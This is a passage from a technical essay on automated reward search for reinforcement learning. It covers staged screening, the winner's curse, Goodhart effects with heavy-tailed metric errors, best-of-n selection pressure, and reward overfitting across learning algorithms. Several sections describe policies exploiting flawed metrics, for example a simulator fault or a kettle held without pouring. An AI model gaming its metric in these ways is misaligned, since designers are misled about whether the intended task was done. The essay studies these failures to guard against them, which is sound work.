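A harder test used 96 rewards for Ant, the four-legged runner, with a budget of 15 full training runs. Dividing the budget equally would have given each reward about 16% of a run. Zhang and colleagues later trained policies on all 96 rewards in full, with five seeds each. Average scores ranged from 0 to 10.24, and the rewards ORSO had selected ranked first, fifth and eighth. Early scores on Ant were evidently good enough to tell the strongest rewards from the rest.

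### Screening before full training

Some checks need no training. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) searches for rewards for training a robot to cross a crowd, using three stages that each take more computation than the last.

The stage that needs the least compute uses 100 recorded scenarios with ten robot trajectories each. Fixed rules rank the trajectories at every moment, putting success above progress and progress above collision. A second ranking orders them by the total reward the candidate function has given each one so far. The candidate's score is the average Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. A language model alters and combines eight reward functions over ten generations to raise this score.

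This check can catch a reward that encourages the wrong behavior. Zhao and colleagues print a starting reward whose progress term grows with the robot's distance from its starting point, regardless of where the goal is. But the check selects rewards that describe the task correctly, whether or not an agent can learn from them. It would reject the best reward for Sorg's short-lived fishing agents, because that reward ranked worms above fish. It also can't detect an exploit that doesn't appear in any of the recorded trajectories.

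In each of the next stage's 16 rounds, a small policy trains on each reward for 8,000 steps, and the language model revises the reward based on the results. This favours rewards that quickly improve a small policy's performance in test episodes of only 100 steps. The last stage trains full policies for 10 million steps over three rounds. Zhao and colleagues say that only a small subset of the candidates reaches this stage, but all eight do in their pseudocode, which makes 24 full runs. Most of the saving in compute would then come from using small policies and short training runs for the early revisions.

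| Reward design method | Success (%) | Collisions (%) | Intrusion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 89.35 | 7.88 | 4.18 |
| Eureka | 86.71 | 10.03 | 7.26 |
| CARD | 91.35 | 6.12 | 7.20 |
| EvoNav | 93.22 | 4.47 | 7.71 |

These results are for crowds whose members vary at random. CARD, another language-model method, used 36 GPU hours, compared with 9.2 for EvoNav. EvoNav has the fewest collisions but the highest intrusion ratio, which is the share of time the robot is in space where people are about to walk. Its ranking rules don't consider intrusion, but that can't fully explain the result, because the later stages do measure it and Eureka and CARD have nearly as much.

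Most of the improvement came before full training. Rewards from the stage that used the least compute gave 90.11% success on their own, and adding the small policies raised this to 92.93%. The full runs added only 0.29 points to the success rate. They also cut collisions from 5.85% to 4.47%, but timeouts rose from 1.35% to 2.31%.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the stages using less compute predict the results of full training, since the scores from all three stages have similar distributions. But the distributions would look the same even if the best and worst candidates swapped places between stages. Measuring the correlation between the candidates' rankings at different stages would test this.

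### Rewards that suit a policy at one stage

So far each candidate has started from an untrained policy. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *RHYVE* that a reward's usefulness depends on how competent the policy already is. The RHyVE method saves a partly trained policy and the rest of its training state, briefly trains one copy on each candidate reward, and scores all the copies on the same metric. Because the copies start from the same point, luck earlier in training doesn't affect the comparison.

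Wu and colleagues compared three rewards on FrankaCabinet, the drawer task. In the table below, A, B and C are the rewards, and the columns give the number of updates in each short run. An asterisk means that the same reward won in at least 75% of repeated runs and that its lead was clear.

| Checkpoint | 50 updates | 100 updates | 200 updates | 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | A | A | A | A |
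| 1,000 | B | C | C\* | C\* |
| 1,500 | B\* | B\* | C | C\* |
| 2,000 | B | B | C | C\* |

At checkpoint 1,500, reward B always ranked first when runs lasted 100 updates, and reward C always ranked first when they lasted 400. Both results meet the standard for reliability, so repeating a short test confirms only which reward helps most over that many updates and doesn't protect against a wrong ranking.

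If the winning reward changes as the policy improves, the designer can train on one reward and then switch to another. Wu and colleagues trained on a reward with frequent hints for 50 epochs and then on one closer to the task. Over eight seeds, peak success averaged 0.389, compared with 0.215 for the second reward alone. Success at the end of training was 0.163, compared with 0.022. The difference in peak success could easily be chance (p = 0.305), and the schedule did worse on three of the eight seeds. When the second reward alone also got the extra training time that the tests had used, its peak success rose to 0.339, but its final success was still low, at 0.019.

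If both numbers count epochs, the switch at 50 also came long before checkpoint 1,000, where the tests first became reliable. The result is therefore better evidence for using two rewards in sequence than for using the tests to time the switch. Three simple rules that chose rewards during training, none of them the full ORSO method, did worse than no switching, with peaks between 0.05 and 0.11.

Larger batches made the short tests less reliable. On FrankaCabinet, they always identified the best reward among three or five candidates, but only half the time among ten. The best reward always ranked in the top three, so keeping the top three candidates would have avoided the mistake.

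### Choosing a budget

A pilot can show how far to trust early scores on a particular task. The designer trains about eight varied candidates to the end, records F at regular checkpoints, and finds the earliest one from which the eventual winner stays in the top half. The runs also serve as the first batch of the search. Using more than one seed per candidate helps, because noise between seeds can make curves cross too. The choice then depends on what the curves look like:

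- **Uniform.** Train every candidate to the end if the budget allows it, or if the eventual winner emerges only late. If money is short in the second case, try fewer candidates and keep the runs long.
- **Staged.** If the eventual winner is in the top half from an early checkpoint onwards, start halving there and no earlier. Checks without training can come first, but they should remove only clear failures, such as programs that crash.
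- **Adaptive.** If early scores are informative but candidates reveal their quality at different times, use a rule such as D³RB that keeps returning to the weaker ones. This requires a setup that can pause and resume training, and a guaranteed minimum for each candidate gives slow starters some protection.

With a staged or adaptive budget, the designer should also pick a few rejected candidates at random and train policies on them to the end. If one of these policies beats the winner's, the screening was too strict.

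## Reading the winner's score

The winning score in a reward search is too high on average, even if F measures exactly what the designer wants. When there are many candidates, the winner is usually a good reward that also had a lucky seed, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next run. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that it affects decisions in general. When someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, its true value is on average lower than the estimate, even if each estimate on its own is unbiased.

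### How much of the lead is luck

Write a candidate's score as S = Q + E. Q is the candidate's quality, meaning the average F its policies would reach over all possible seeds. E is the seed noise, which is the luck of one training run and averages zero. Suppose that quality varies across candidates according to a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ_Q. Suppose also that the noise is normal with standard deviation σ_E and has nothing to do with quality. The scores then have a standard deviation of

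σ_S = √(σ_Q² + σ_E²).

Let m be the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The value of m is 0.85 for 3 draws, 1.42 for 8, 1.77 for 16 and 2.43 for 80. The best of n scores therefore averages μ + mσ_S.

To find the quality behind that score, use a standard property of normal variables. The best estimate of a candidate's quality, given its score, is

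μ + k(S − μ), where k = σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²).

A fraction k of any lead over the average is quality and the rest is luck. The search selects on S alone, so the same fraction applies to the winner:

- expected score: μ + mσ_S
- expected quality: μ + mσ_Q²/σ_S
- expected overstatement: mσ_E²/σ_S

If both standard deviations are 0.1, then σ_S is 0.141 and k is one half. The best of 16 candidates scores about 0.25 above average, but its quality is only about 0.125 above average, so a designer who uses the winning score to report the gain will report about twice the true gain.

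The fraction k is also the share of the variation in scores that comes from the choice of reward. Wang and colleagues' experiments give rough values for k of 0.96 on the DoorKey-8×8 grid world and 0.07 on the one-legged Hopper. On DoorKey, nearly all of the winner's lead would come from the quality of its reward, while on Hopper more than nine tenths of the lead would be luck.

The overstatement is largest when the candidates are close in quality. Smith and Winkler illustrated this with three options and estimates whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. When the options are equally good, the expected disappointment is 0.85. When neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, and the best option wins 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the disappointment falls to 0.07. These figures are from their 2007 correction, because their original figures understated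 the effect, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54.

The last rounds of a search often resemble the first of these cases, because the proposer makes small changes to one parent. Suppose the 16 candidates in a round differ in quality by a standard deviation of only 0.02, with seed noise still at 0.1. The highest-scoring one will be about 0.18 above the average, but only 0.007 of that gap comes from higher quality. A plot of the best score in each round can therefore look like steady progress after the rewards have stopped improving.

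### More candidates or more runs

Averaging r runs per candidate reduces the noise variance from σ_E² to σ_E²/r, but leaves fewer runs for testing other candidates. The table shows four ways to divide about 16 training runs, again with both standard deviations at 0.1. All values are relative to the average candidate.

| Candidates | Runs each | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
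| 16 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.174 | 0.116 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.115 | 0.092 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.093 | 0.077 | 0.015 |

The first row has the least accurate score but the best reward. With three candidates and five runs each, the winner's score is nearly right, but the winning reward is only about 0.08 better than average. Single runs are good enough for choosing when the noise is no larger than the differences in quality. With much noisier training (σ_E = 0.3), eight candidates with two runs each do slightly better than 16 with one run each, giving a quality gain of 0.061 instead of 0.056.

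The reported score has to come from re-evaluating the winner in new runs, on seeds that played no part in the selection. The average of five such runs has a standard error of 0.1/√5, or about 0.045, and is not biased upward. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), all three finalists chosen by an evolutionary optimiser scored lower on fresh seeds.

The alternative is to correct the score by calculation. Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as noisy and pulling it towards the value expected beforehand, as multiplying the lead by k does. Statisticians call this shrinkage. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) develops a version for settings with so many results that repeating the winning tests would be impractical, and reports less bias than with existing methods in simulations and in evaluations at Meta.

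Re-evaluation is usually practical in a reward search, since five extra runs add little to 80. Shrinkage is more useful during the search, when some candidates have had more runs than others. Suppose one candidate scored 0.25 above average in a single run and another averaged 0.16 above over five runs. With the standard deviations used above, k is 0.5 for the single run and 0.83 for the average of five, so the quality estimates are 0.125 and 0.133. The second candidate is the better choice despite its lower score. If every candidate has had the same number of runs, shrinkage doesn't change their order.

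The correction is only as good as the estimates of σ_Q and σ_E. Training a few candidates on several seeds gives a rough value for the noise, but scores in a reward search are often far from normally distributed. For instance, many candidates may score exactly zero while a few succeed.

### Applying this to Eureka

Eureka mostly divides its runs this way, using one run per candidate to choose a reward and five new runs of the chosen reward to compare it with human rewards. The winner's curse from choosing among 80 candidates therefore does not inflate the paper's main results, though it does affect the scores printed beside individual rewards from the search, such as those for the running humanoid.

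Noise also affects which reward the search returns. Suppose the first round's winner scored 0.25 with a quality of 0.125, as in the example above. A later candidate with a quality of 0.2 is better, but it replaces the earlier one only if its single run scores above 0.25, and the probability of that is about 31%. A designer can reduce the risk of missing a better reward by recording the three or so highest-scoring rewards from the whole search and giving each five fresh runs. Choosing the best of these is a second, milder selection, so a score for publication needs another set of runs.

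One of the two smaller selections that remain in Eureka's reported results is the choice of the best of five searches. If Ma and colleagues chose it by the scores in the search, the five later runs re-evaluate it without selection bias. If they chose it by comparing five-run averages, the winner's average is slightly too high. With seed noise of 0.1 and five equally good rewards, the excess would be 1.16 × 0.045, or about 0.05. The human reward was not selected using the runs that scored it.

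The other is the use of each run's highest checkpoint. Even with ten checkpoints for every method, this tends to favor methods whose scores fluctuate more. If the ten values vary independently around a constant level with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest is about 0.03 above that level, and with a standard deviation of 0.05 it is about 0.08 above. The effect is smaller for most real curves, because they rise during training and fewer than ten checkpoints have a realistic chance of being the highest. Ma and colleagues note that on the two-handed tasks, training was on average less smooth with Eureka's rewards than with the human ones, and suggest that this is because the learning algorithm had been tuned for the human rewards. Reporting the final checkpoint as well would show how much the choice of the highest one matters.

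### The error that fresh seeds repeat

So far quality has meant the average score on F, which may differ from what the designer wants. We can split this quality again, as Q = V + X, where V is how well the reward's policies serve the designer's intent and X is the error in the metric. If F measures distance but not harm to the robot's joints, X is the credit a policy gets for distance it gained by harming them.

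The noise E changes with every seed, but X is a property of the reward. If a reward trains policies that hold a kettle beside a bucket without pouring, it will probably produce the same behavior on five fresh seeds, and the kettle metric will count all five as successes. A high score on re-evaluation therefore shows that the reward reliably does well on F, but gives no evidence that F is right.

Selection favors a high score regardless of which of the three parts it comes from. Suppose V, X and E are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of 16 candidates then scores about 0.31 above average, with about 0.10 from each part. Re-evaluation removes the part from seed noise, which leaves the score about 0.20 above average, and half of that is metric error. The designer needs other evidence to identify this error, such as a withheld measure or an inspection of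 the policy.

In this example selection still helps, because the winner serves the intent better than an average candidate does. That can fail if error and intent are related. With seed noise set aside, the winner's expected gain in intent is proportional to

σ_V² + ρσ_Vσ_X,

where ρ is the correlation between V and X. If the error varies twice as much as the intent, the gain is negative whenever ρ is below −0.5. This could happen if the fastest gaits were also by far the most damaging. Every round of selection on speed would then make the robot worse on average by the designer's standard, while F rose.

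### Rare, very large errors

The normal distribution has a thin tail, so very large errors almost never occur under it. Real metrics, however, can have exploits, which are rare behaviours with a huge score. For example, a fault in a simulator might let a robot launch itself across the room, which would score very highly on a metric that measures distance.

For example, suppose that intent is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and that F measures it perfectly, except that one reward in 1,000 leads to an exploit that adds 10 to the score. A reward with the exploit outscores every reward without it, but its intent is no better than average.

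| Candidates | Chance of at least one exploit | Winner's intent with exploits possible | Winner's intent without exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2% | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 80 | 8% | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 400 | 33% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.9 | 3.5 |

A search of 80 candidates loses little. A search of 3,000 returns a reward that serves the intent worse, on average, than the best of 16, even though it scores higher on F than the winners of the smaller searches. With far more candidates, the winner would serve the intent somewhat better, because the search could choose the best among many exploiting rewards. This recovery happens only because every exploit here is worth the same amount.

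Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out what happens when there is no such limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. They study language models trained on human feedback, but two of their theorems apply to any selection by a threshold. They take a score that is the sum of V and an independent error X, keep only the cases where the score exceeds a threshold t, and examine how the average V changes as t rises. Keeping the best of n candidates is similar, with a threshold that rises as n grows.

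The answer depends on the tail of X, meaning how fast the probability of an error above x falls as x grows. If it falls faster than any exponential, as it does for a normal distribution, and V has no upper limit, the average V rises without limit as selection gets stronger, even though the metric contains error. If the probability falls more slowly than any exponential (a heavy tail) and V has a much lighter tail, the average V returns to what it was before selection, so extreme selection is no better than a random pick. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

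This is because a very high total can arise in two ways. If the tails are thin, V and the error X are probably both fairly large, since an extreme value of either is so rare. If X is heavy-tailed, the high total probably comes from an enormous X alone, and V could have any value.

Both theorems assume that error and intent are independent, and Kwa and colleagues expect real metrics to violate this. They give an example in which selection stops working even though the tails are thin. V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so the metric is exact for very good and very bad outcomes and noisy for middling ones. A score of 10 could come from an outcome that good, measured exactly, or from a middling outcome with a large error, and the second is far more likely. The average V therefore levels off as the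 threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the normal tail formula gives 1, because the middling outcomes with V nearest 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score. A metric that checks only part of a task could behave like this if policies that partly complete the task can get much more undeserved credit than policies that do all of it.

Kwa and colleagues also looked at the tails of the scores from two reward models, neural networks trained to score text as people would. The scores looked thin-tailed in most tests, and ambiguous when one of the models scored random text. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are thin-tailed. Yet Gao and colleagues had already found that optimising against small reward models eventually makes the results worse. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to errors that depend on quality. Both results are weak evidence about a distance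 formula in a physics simulator, where an error can be as large as the simulator permits.

A limit on F helps with this problem. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded score rules out the catastrophic case. With a bounded score such as a success rate, which can't exceed 1, an exploit ties with honest success instead of beating it by a wide margin. The limit is a drawback if extreme values are real. Their example is a trading program with clipped profits, which would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses. For a running robot, the designer could cap F at the fastest speed that seems physically plausible.

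A large gap between the top two scores may also be a warning. Among 16 normally distributed scores, the highest is on average about half a standard deviation above the runner-up. A winner that leads by several standard deviations might be a breakthrough, a lucky run or an exploit. Retraining with new seeds can rule out luck, and watching the policy is usually the quickest way to tell a breakthrough from an exploit.

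### Measuring the pressure on the metric

The more strongly a search selects on F, the more F's errors matter, so it helps to measure the strength of selection. One way is to compare the rewards that the search returns with those it would return by picking at random. The usual measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely selection makes each reward, averaged over the rewards that selection returns, and its unit is the nat. A rule that picks at random from the better half of the candidates makes each of those twice as likely, so its KL divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

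For the best of n, rank all the rewards the proposer might write by score and let u be a reward's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random pick is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The best of n has density nuⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. The average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) under that density is ln n + (n − 1) times the average of ln u, and the average of ln u is −1/n. The divergence is therefore

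ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers treat it as exact. It is nearly exact when the same candidate rarely appears twice, but can be far too high when there are few distinct outcomes. With two equally likely outcomes, for instance, the most selection can do is always choose the better one, so the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is. A proposer that keeps writing the same few rewards limits the selection pressure in the same way. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, reached the same bound by another route that also covers continuous outcomes.

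For one Eureka round of 16 candidates, the bound is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats. For five rounds it is about 9.2 nats, measured against a process that carries a random candidate forward each time. For a single round of 80 candidates, which takes the same number of training runs, the bound would be only 3.4 nats. Splitting the runs into rounds adds more selection pressure because each round starts from rewards that the previous one selected. The figure of 9.2 leaves out the final step, in which Eureka returns the best of the five winners instead of a random one. That step can add at most ln 5, or 1.6 nats.

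The stopping rule also matters. A designer might sample until a candidate passes a fixed score. If one candidate in 16 passes, this takes 16 runs on average, the same as picking the best of 16. But Beirami and colleagues' formula for sampling until a candidate passes gives ln 16, or 2.77 nats.

If the error is normally distributed, the number of nats limits how much undeserved score the selection can add. Moving the average of a normal distribution by d standard deviations requires at least d²/2 nats, so 1.84 nats can raise the average error by at most 1.9 standard deviations, and 9.2 nats by at most 4.3. Kwa and colleagues prove that heavy-tailed errors have no such limit, because shifting a tiny amount of probability towards an enormous error can raise the average by any amount.

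### Why training on the metric pushes harder

When an agent is trained directly on F, thousands of updates move its policy towards whatever raises F. In a reward search, the learner optimises the candidate reward R just as hard, but F affects the outcome only through the choice among finished policies and the summaries that the proposer reads. A behaviour that exploits F can therefore win only if training on some candidate reward happens to produce it.

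Picking the best of n makes no outcome more than n times as likely as it was under a random pick. If one candidate in a million leads to a particular exploit, the best of 80 will lead to it at most 80 times in a million. This limit doesn't apply to a learner trained on F. If each small step towards the exploit raises the return, training can reach a behaviour that no random candidate would have produced.

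Repeated rounds narrow this difference. Over five rounds of 16, the ceiling on the increase is 16⁵, or about a million, which is too high to protect against the exploit in the example. To produce such an increase, selection would still have to favour a candidate that leads towards the exploit in every round. Five rounds allow far less of this step-by-step progress than thousands of training updates, but a search with hundreds of rounds would come closer to training on F.

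The bound also covers only the effect of selection. Eureka's prompt includes the values of F and an instruction to write a reward that improves on them, so the language model is already optimizing for F before any selection takes place. A random pick from the fifth batch of such a search may already exploit the metric, and the 9.2 nats would not include this.

The advantage disappears if the proposer writes F into the reward. In Eureka's humanoid task, the code in the prompt includes two variables, `potentials` and `prev_potentials`, which hold the negative distance to the target now and one step earlier, divided by the length of a time step. Subtracting the second from the first gives the robot's progress, which is F up to a constant factor, so a language model can reproduce F in one line of code. The agent then trains on F directly, which puts F under the full optimization pressure of training,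 and selection favours such a reward if the agent learns well from it.

A close substitute for F has much the same effect. An exponential of forward speed dominated the second-round humanoid reward described earlier, and forward speed is nearly the same as progress towards a distant target. This matters only where F leaves something out. In that case, the designer can calculate F alongside the candidate reward during a training run and see whether one term in the reward simply follows it. If one does, the search protects against F's errors little better than training on F would have. Removing the variables from the prompt would restore the separation, but for a task like running it would also remove the information most useful for writing a reward.

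## Checking the reward with other learning algorithms

Re-evaluating a reward on new seeds reuses the same learning setup, so a reward that scored best because it suits that algorithm, its hyperparameters or the training budget will do well again. For example, when Ma and colleagues retrained policies on Eureka's rewards, they used the same PPO settings as in the search.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, call such a reward overfitted. Let D₁ be the setups used to choose the reward and D the wider range in which someone might use it. A reward R₁ is overfitted to D₁ if there is another reward R₂ for which both of these hold:

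average of F(A(R₁)) over D₁ > average of F(A(R₂)) over D₁

average of F(A(R₁)) over D < average of F(A(R₂)) over D

R₁ beats R₂ in the setups used to select it but loses to R₂ across the wider range. Whether this holds depends on D, which the designer has to specify. Booth and colleagues also let D include other environments, but in their main experiments they vary only the algorithm and its hyperparameters.

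### The same rewards in different setups

They used a version of Hungry-Thirsty with episodes of 200 steps, where F is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A reward is again four numbers, written in the order hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither. Each number could take nine values, and removing rewards that obviously make it best to stay at the water left 5,196 candidates. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each candidate in every setup, for 2,000 episodes, and added up F over all of training.

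They then compared the rankings from different setups using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of rewards in the same order, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and 0 if they agree on half. A correlation of 0.07 means that, ties aside, the rankings agree on 53.5% of pairs, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

Training neural networks on 5,196 rewards would have taken too long, so the comparison of algorithms used 107 rewards that experts had written. The comparison included PPO, Q-learning, DDQN (which replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network) and A2C (a relative of PPO that does not limit the size of each update).

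| Rewards | Setups compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 5,196 | Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |
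| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |

With 107 rewards, a correlation can be off by about 0.13 through chance, so the small negative correlations are not evidence that rewards that work well for one algorithm work badly for another. The correlation is highest between PPO and A2C, the two most similar algorithms. The best reward for both is the metric itself, [0, 0, 1, 1].

### A good reward that fails at one discount factor

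The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] gives 0.1 when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 on every other step. This is almost equivalent to the metric, because it equals −1 plus a bonus of 1.1 for being fed and not thirsty, and adding a constant does not change the best behaviour in this world. In 1,000 further training runs, agents with a discount factor of 0.8 were fed on about 47 steps per episode, compared with about 6 for agents with a discount factor of 0.99.

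The likely reason is how far the agent's estimates have to fall. Suppose they start at zero and the agent has not yet found any food. Each update then changes an estimate q by

α(−1 + γq − q),

where α is the learning rate and γ the discount factor. The estimates stop falling at −1/(1 − γ), which is −5 for a discount factor of 0.8 and −100 for 0.99. Getting about two thirds of the way there takes 1/(α(1 − γ)) updates of each estimate. With a learning rate of 0.05, that is 100 updates in one case and 2,000 in the other.

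Training lasted 400,000 steps. The grid has 36 squares, four combinations of hunger and thirst, and six actions, so there are 864 estimates to learn and each gets about 460 updates. That is enough with a discount factor of 0.8, but at 0.99 the estimates fall only about a fifth of the way to their final values. While they are still falling, the actions the agent has tried least have the highest estimates, so it keeps exploring instead of returning to the food. A small penalty per step helped Singh and colleagues' agents explore, but the large penalty here probably kept the agent exploring throughout training.

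### A reward that works across discount factors

A few rewards could do well everywhere even though correlations across thousands of rewards are low. Booth and colleagues retrained agents 1,000 times on some of the best and most variable rewards. The averages below are the midpoints of the intervals they report, in thousands of fed steps over all of training. A dash means they list no result.

| Reward | Discount 0.99 | Discount 0.8 | Discount 0.5 |
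|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 98 | 107 | 101 |
| [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] | 99 | 82 | 10 |
| [−0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.5] | 81 | 88 | – |
| [−1, −1, 0, 1] | 60 | – | 99 |
| [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] | 13 | 94 | – |

The top two rows fit the definition of overfitting. At a discount factor of 0.99, the two rewards perform about equally, and the small lead of [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] could be chance. Averaged over the three discount factors, it scores 64 and the other reward scores 102. Its weakness is that it penalises a hungry agent more when the agent is not thirsty, so drinking immediately lowers the agent's reward. At a discount factor of 0.5, a meal five steps away counts for only 3% of its value, which is too little to make up for that loss, so the best policy is never to drink.

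The reward in the top row depends only on hunger. It is the metric with a small constant penalty, the kind of reward a designer would try before starting a search. In the original ten runs, it had the best average at a discount factor of 0.99. The original winners at 0.8 and 0.5 were [−0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.5] and [−1, −1, 0, 1]. In the longer test, neither of them beat the hunger-only reward, even at the discount factor where they had won. They had won originally partly because of lucky seeds, which is the winner's curse rather than overfitting.

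It did worse than the best alternative at the higher learning rate, with 54 against 77, so it isn't the best choice in every setting either. Building a reward from the metric also doesn't guarantee that it will transfer. The reward [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10] also depends only on hunger, but it scored about 300,000 with Q-learning and 60,000 with A2C, perhaps because neural networks are more sensitive to the size of the reward values.

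The most extreme reversals also shrink on retraining. Over ten runs, [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. Over thirty new runs, it averaged about 139,000 with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C. The difference is still large, but only slightly more than half the original one.

### Thirty experts with an hour each

To see whether people overfit rewards in practice, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, an hour to solve Hungry-Thirsty. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and the hyperparameters, and could win a bonus if their agent was among the ten best. On average, each participant tried 4.1 different rewards. All but one participant shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the metric alone.

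Afterwards, the researchers trained DDQN, PPO and A2C agents on every reward that each participant had tried. They counted a participant as having overfitted if an earlier reward beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 with at least one of the three algorithms. By this test, 15 of 22 eligible participants (68%) had overfitted. One participant had tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN but submitted another that scored 1,031.

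The test is looser than the pair of inequalities. A margin of 20,000 over 5,000 episodes is four fed steps per episode, and a typical participant's final reward was compared about nine times, so any one comparison could exceed the margin by chance. The test also doesn't check that the submitted reward was better in the participant's own setup. When the researchers averaged over the three algorithms before comparing, the share fell to 46% (11 of 24), which is still high given that participants had tried only about four rewards each.

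### Computing the best policy directly

A separate test asks what each reward would teach a perfect learner. In a world this small, value iteration can find the answer without any trial and error. It starts by giving every state s a value V(s) of zero, then repeatedly replaces each value with

the maximum over actions of [reward + γ × expected value of the next state].

When the values have almost stopped changing, the best action in each state is the one that gives the maximum. Booth and colleagues did this once for the metric and once for each submitted reward, with the participant's own discount factor, and ran both policies for 100 episodes. A reward was valid in a layout if its policy scored as well on F as the metric's policy.

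Of the 30 rewards, 25 were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were valid when the two were as far apart as possible. So 53% of the experts submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout.

One of the 16 failures was [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. An agent that keeps drinking at the water gets about 0.5 per step. If it goes to the food instead, it gains an extra 0.5 for each step of eating but loses 0.55 for each step of walking back thirsty. In a 4-by-4 grid with the food three steps away, the agent arrives before thirst returns 73% of the time and can then eat for about ten steps. The trip gains about 3.6 and loses at most 1.7. With the food nine steps away, the agent arrives in time only 39% of the time, so the gain falls to 1.9. The walk back loses up to 5, or about 3.4 if the agent turns back as soon as it is thirsty, so staying at the water is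 better. The expert who submitted this reward had warned during the session against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty.

Most participants (83%) set the four numbers by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Ranking the states correctly isn't enough when the agent can stay in a mediocre state indefinitely and keep collecting its reward.

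A reward can have a bad best policy and still train well, because training stops at whatever policy the learner has reached. An agent may find the food early and settle into a useful routine before discovering that standing at the water earns more reward. F is high at that point, so a reward search would keep the reward. A reward can also train badly even though its best policy is right, as [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] did at 0.99. Training runs and the validity test therefore detect different faults.

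Value iteration needs the environment's exact rules and few enough states to list, so it can't be used on a humanoid or a robot hand. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measures a related quantity on larger tasks, the EPIC distance between the best reward from each round of a search and the benchmark's own reward. EPIC distance ignores potential-based shaping, and a distance of zero means the two rewards have the same optimal policies. The correlation between this distance and a reward's score was −0.08 on the Meta-World tasks and 0.08 on the MuJoCo tasks. The distance therefore barely helped predict how well a reward trained policies, though most of the rewards were already fairly close to the benchmark's, which makes a strong correlation less likely.

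### How far the results extend

Hungry-Thirsty is one small grid, and each of its reward functions consists of only four numbers. Changing the discount factor to 0.5 is also a severe test, because it changes which policy is best as well as how the agent learns. Few designers would choose 0.5 for a task where the food can be 16 steps from the water.

The scores also mix the speed of learning with the quality of the final policy, because they add up F over all of training, as in the example of rewards P and Q. Some of the disagreement between setups may therefore come only from differences in learning speed, and the agents that failed at 0.99 might have succeeded with more episodes. Noise lowers rank correlations too, but the published comparison doesn't include two sets of runs from the same setup, which would show the size of this effect.

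Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, found more mixed results on a larger task, LunarLander, where a probe has to land quickly. They paired one reward weight with one PPO hyperparameter at a time and tested 100 values of each. The best weight on distance to the landing platform depended strongly on the hyperparameters. The best weights on velocity depended on them less, and the best weight on tilting stayed near zero. Some weights did badly whatever the hyperparameter was. When the hyperparameters change, some of a reward's weights can therefore be kept while others need retuning.

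Dierkes and colleagues recommend tuning the reward and the hyperparameters together. For a humanoid trained with SAC, the median score was 3,273 with default settings, 4,881 after tuning the hyperparameters, 5,284 after tuning the reward weights and 6,033 after tuning both on the same budget. Joint tuning matched or beat separate tuning in nearly every comparison. However, it selects a reward and hyperparameters that work well together, so the score is evidence about the reward only in that training setup.

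These studies used numbers and weights chosen by people or optimisers, and rewards written by language models may transfer differently to other learners. A reward program with many terms has more ways to suit one learner, but it may also contain structure that helps any learner. The 2026 comparison in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used rewards written by Claude Opus 5 on 21 tasks, but each benchmark had one fixed learner, so it can't show how well those rewards transfer. It used PPO with default settings on Meta-World because a stronger learner solves several of the tasks under almost any reasonable reward. On such tasks, a reward may lose its advantage under a better algorithm without doing any harm.

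### When overfitting matters

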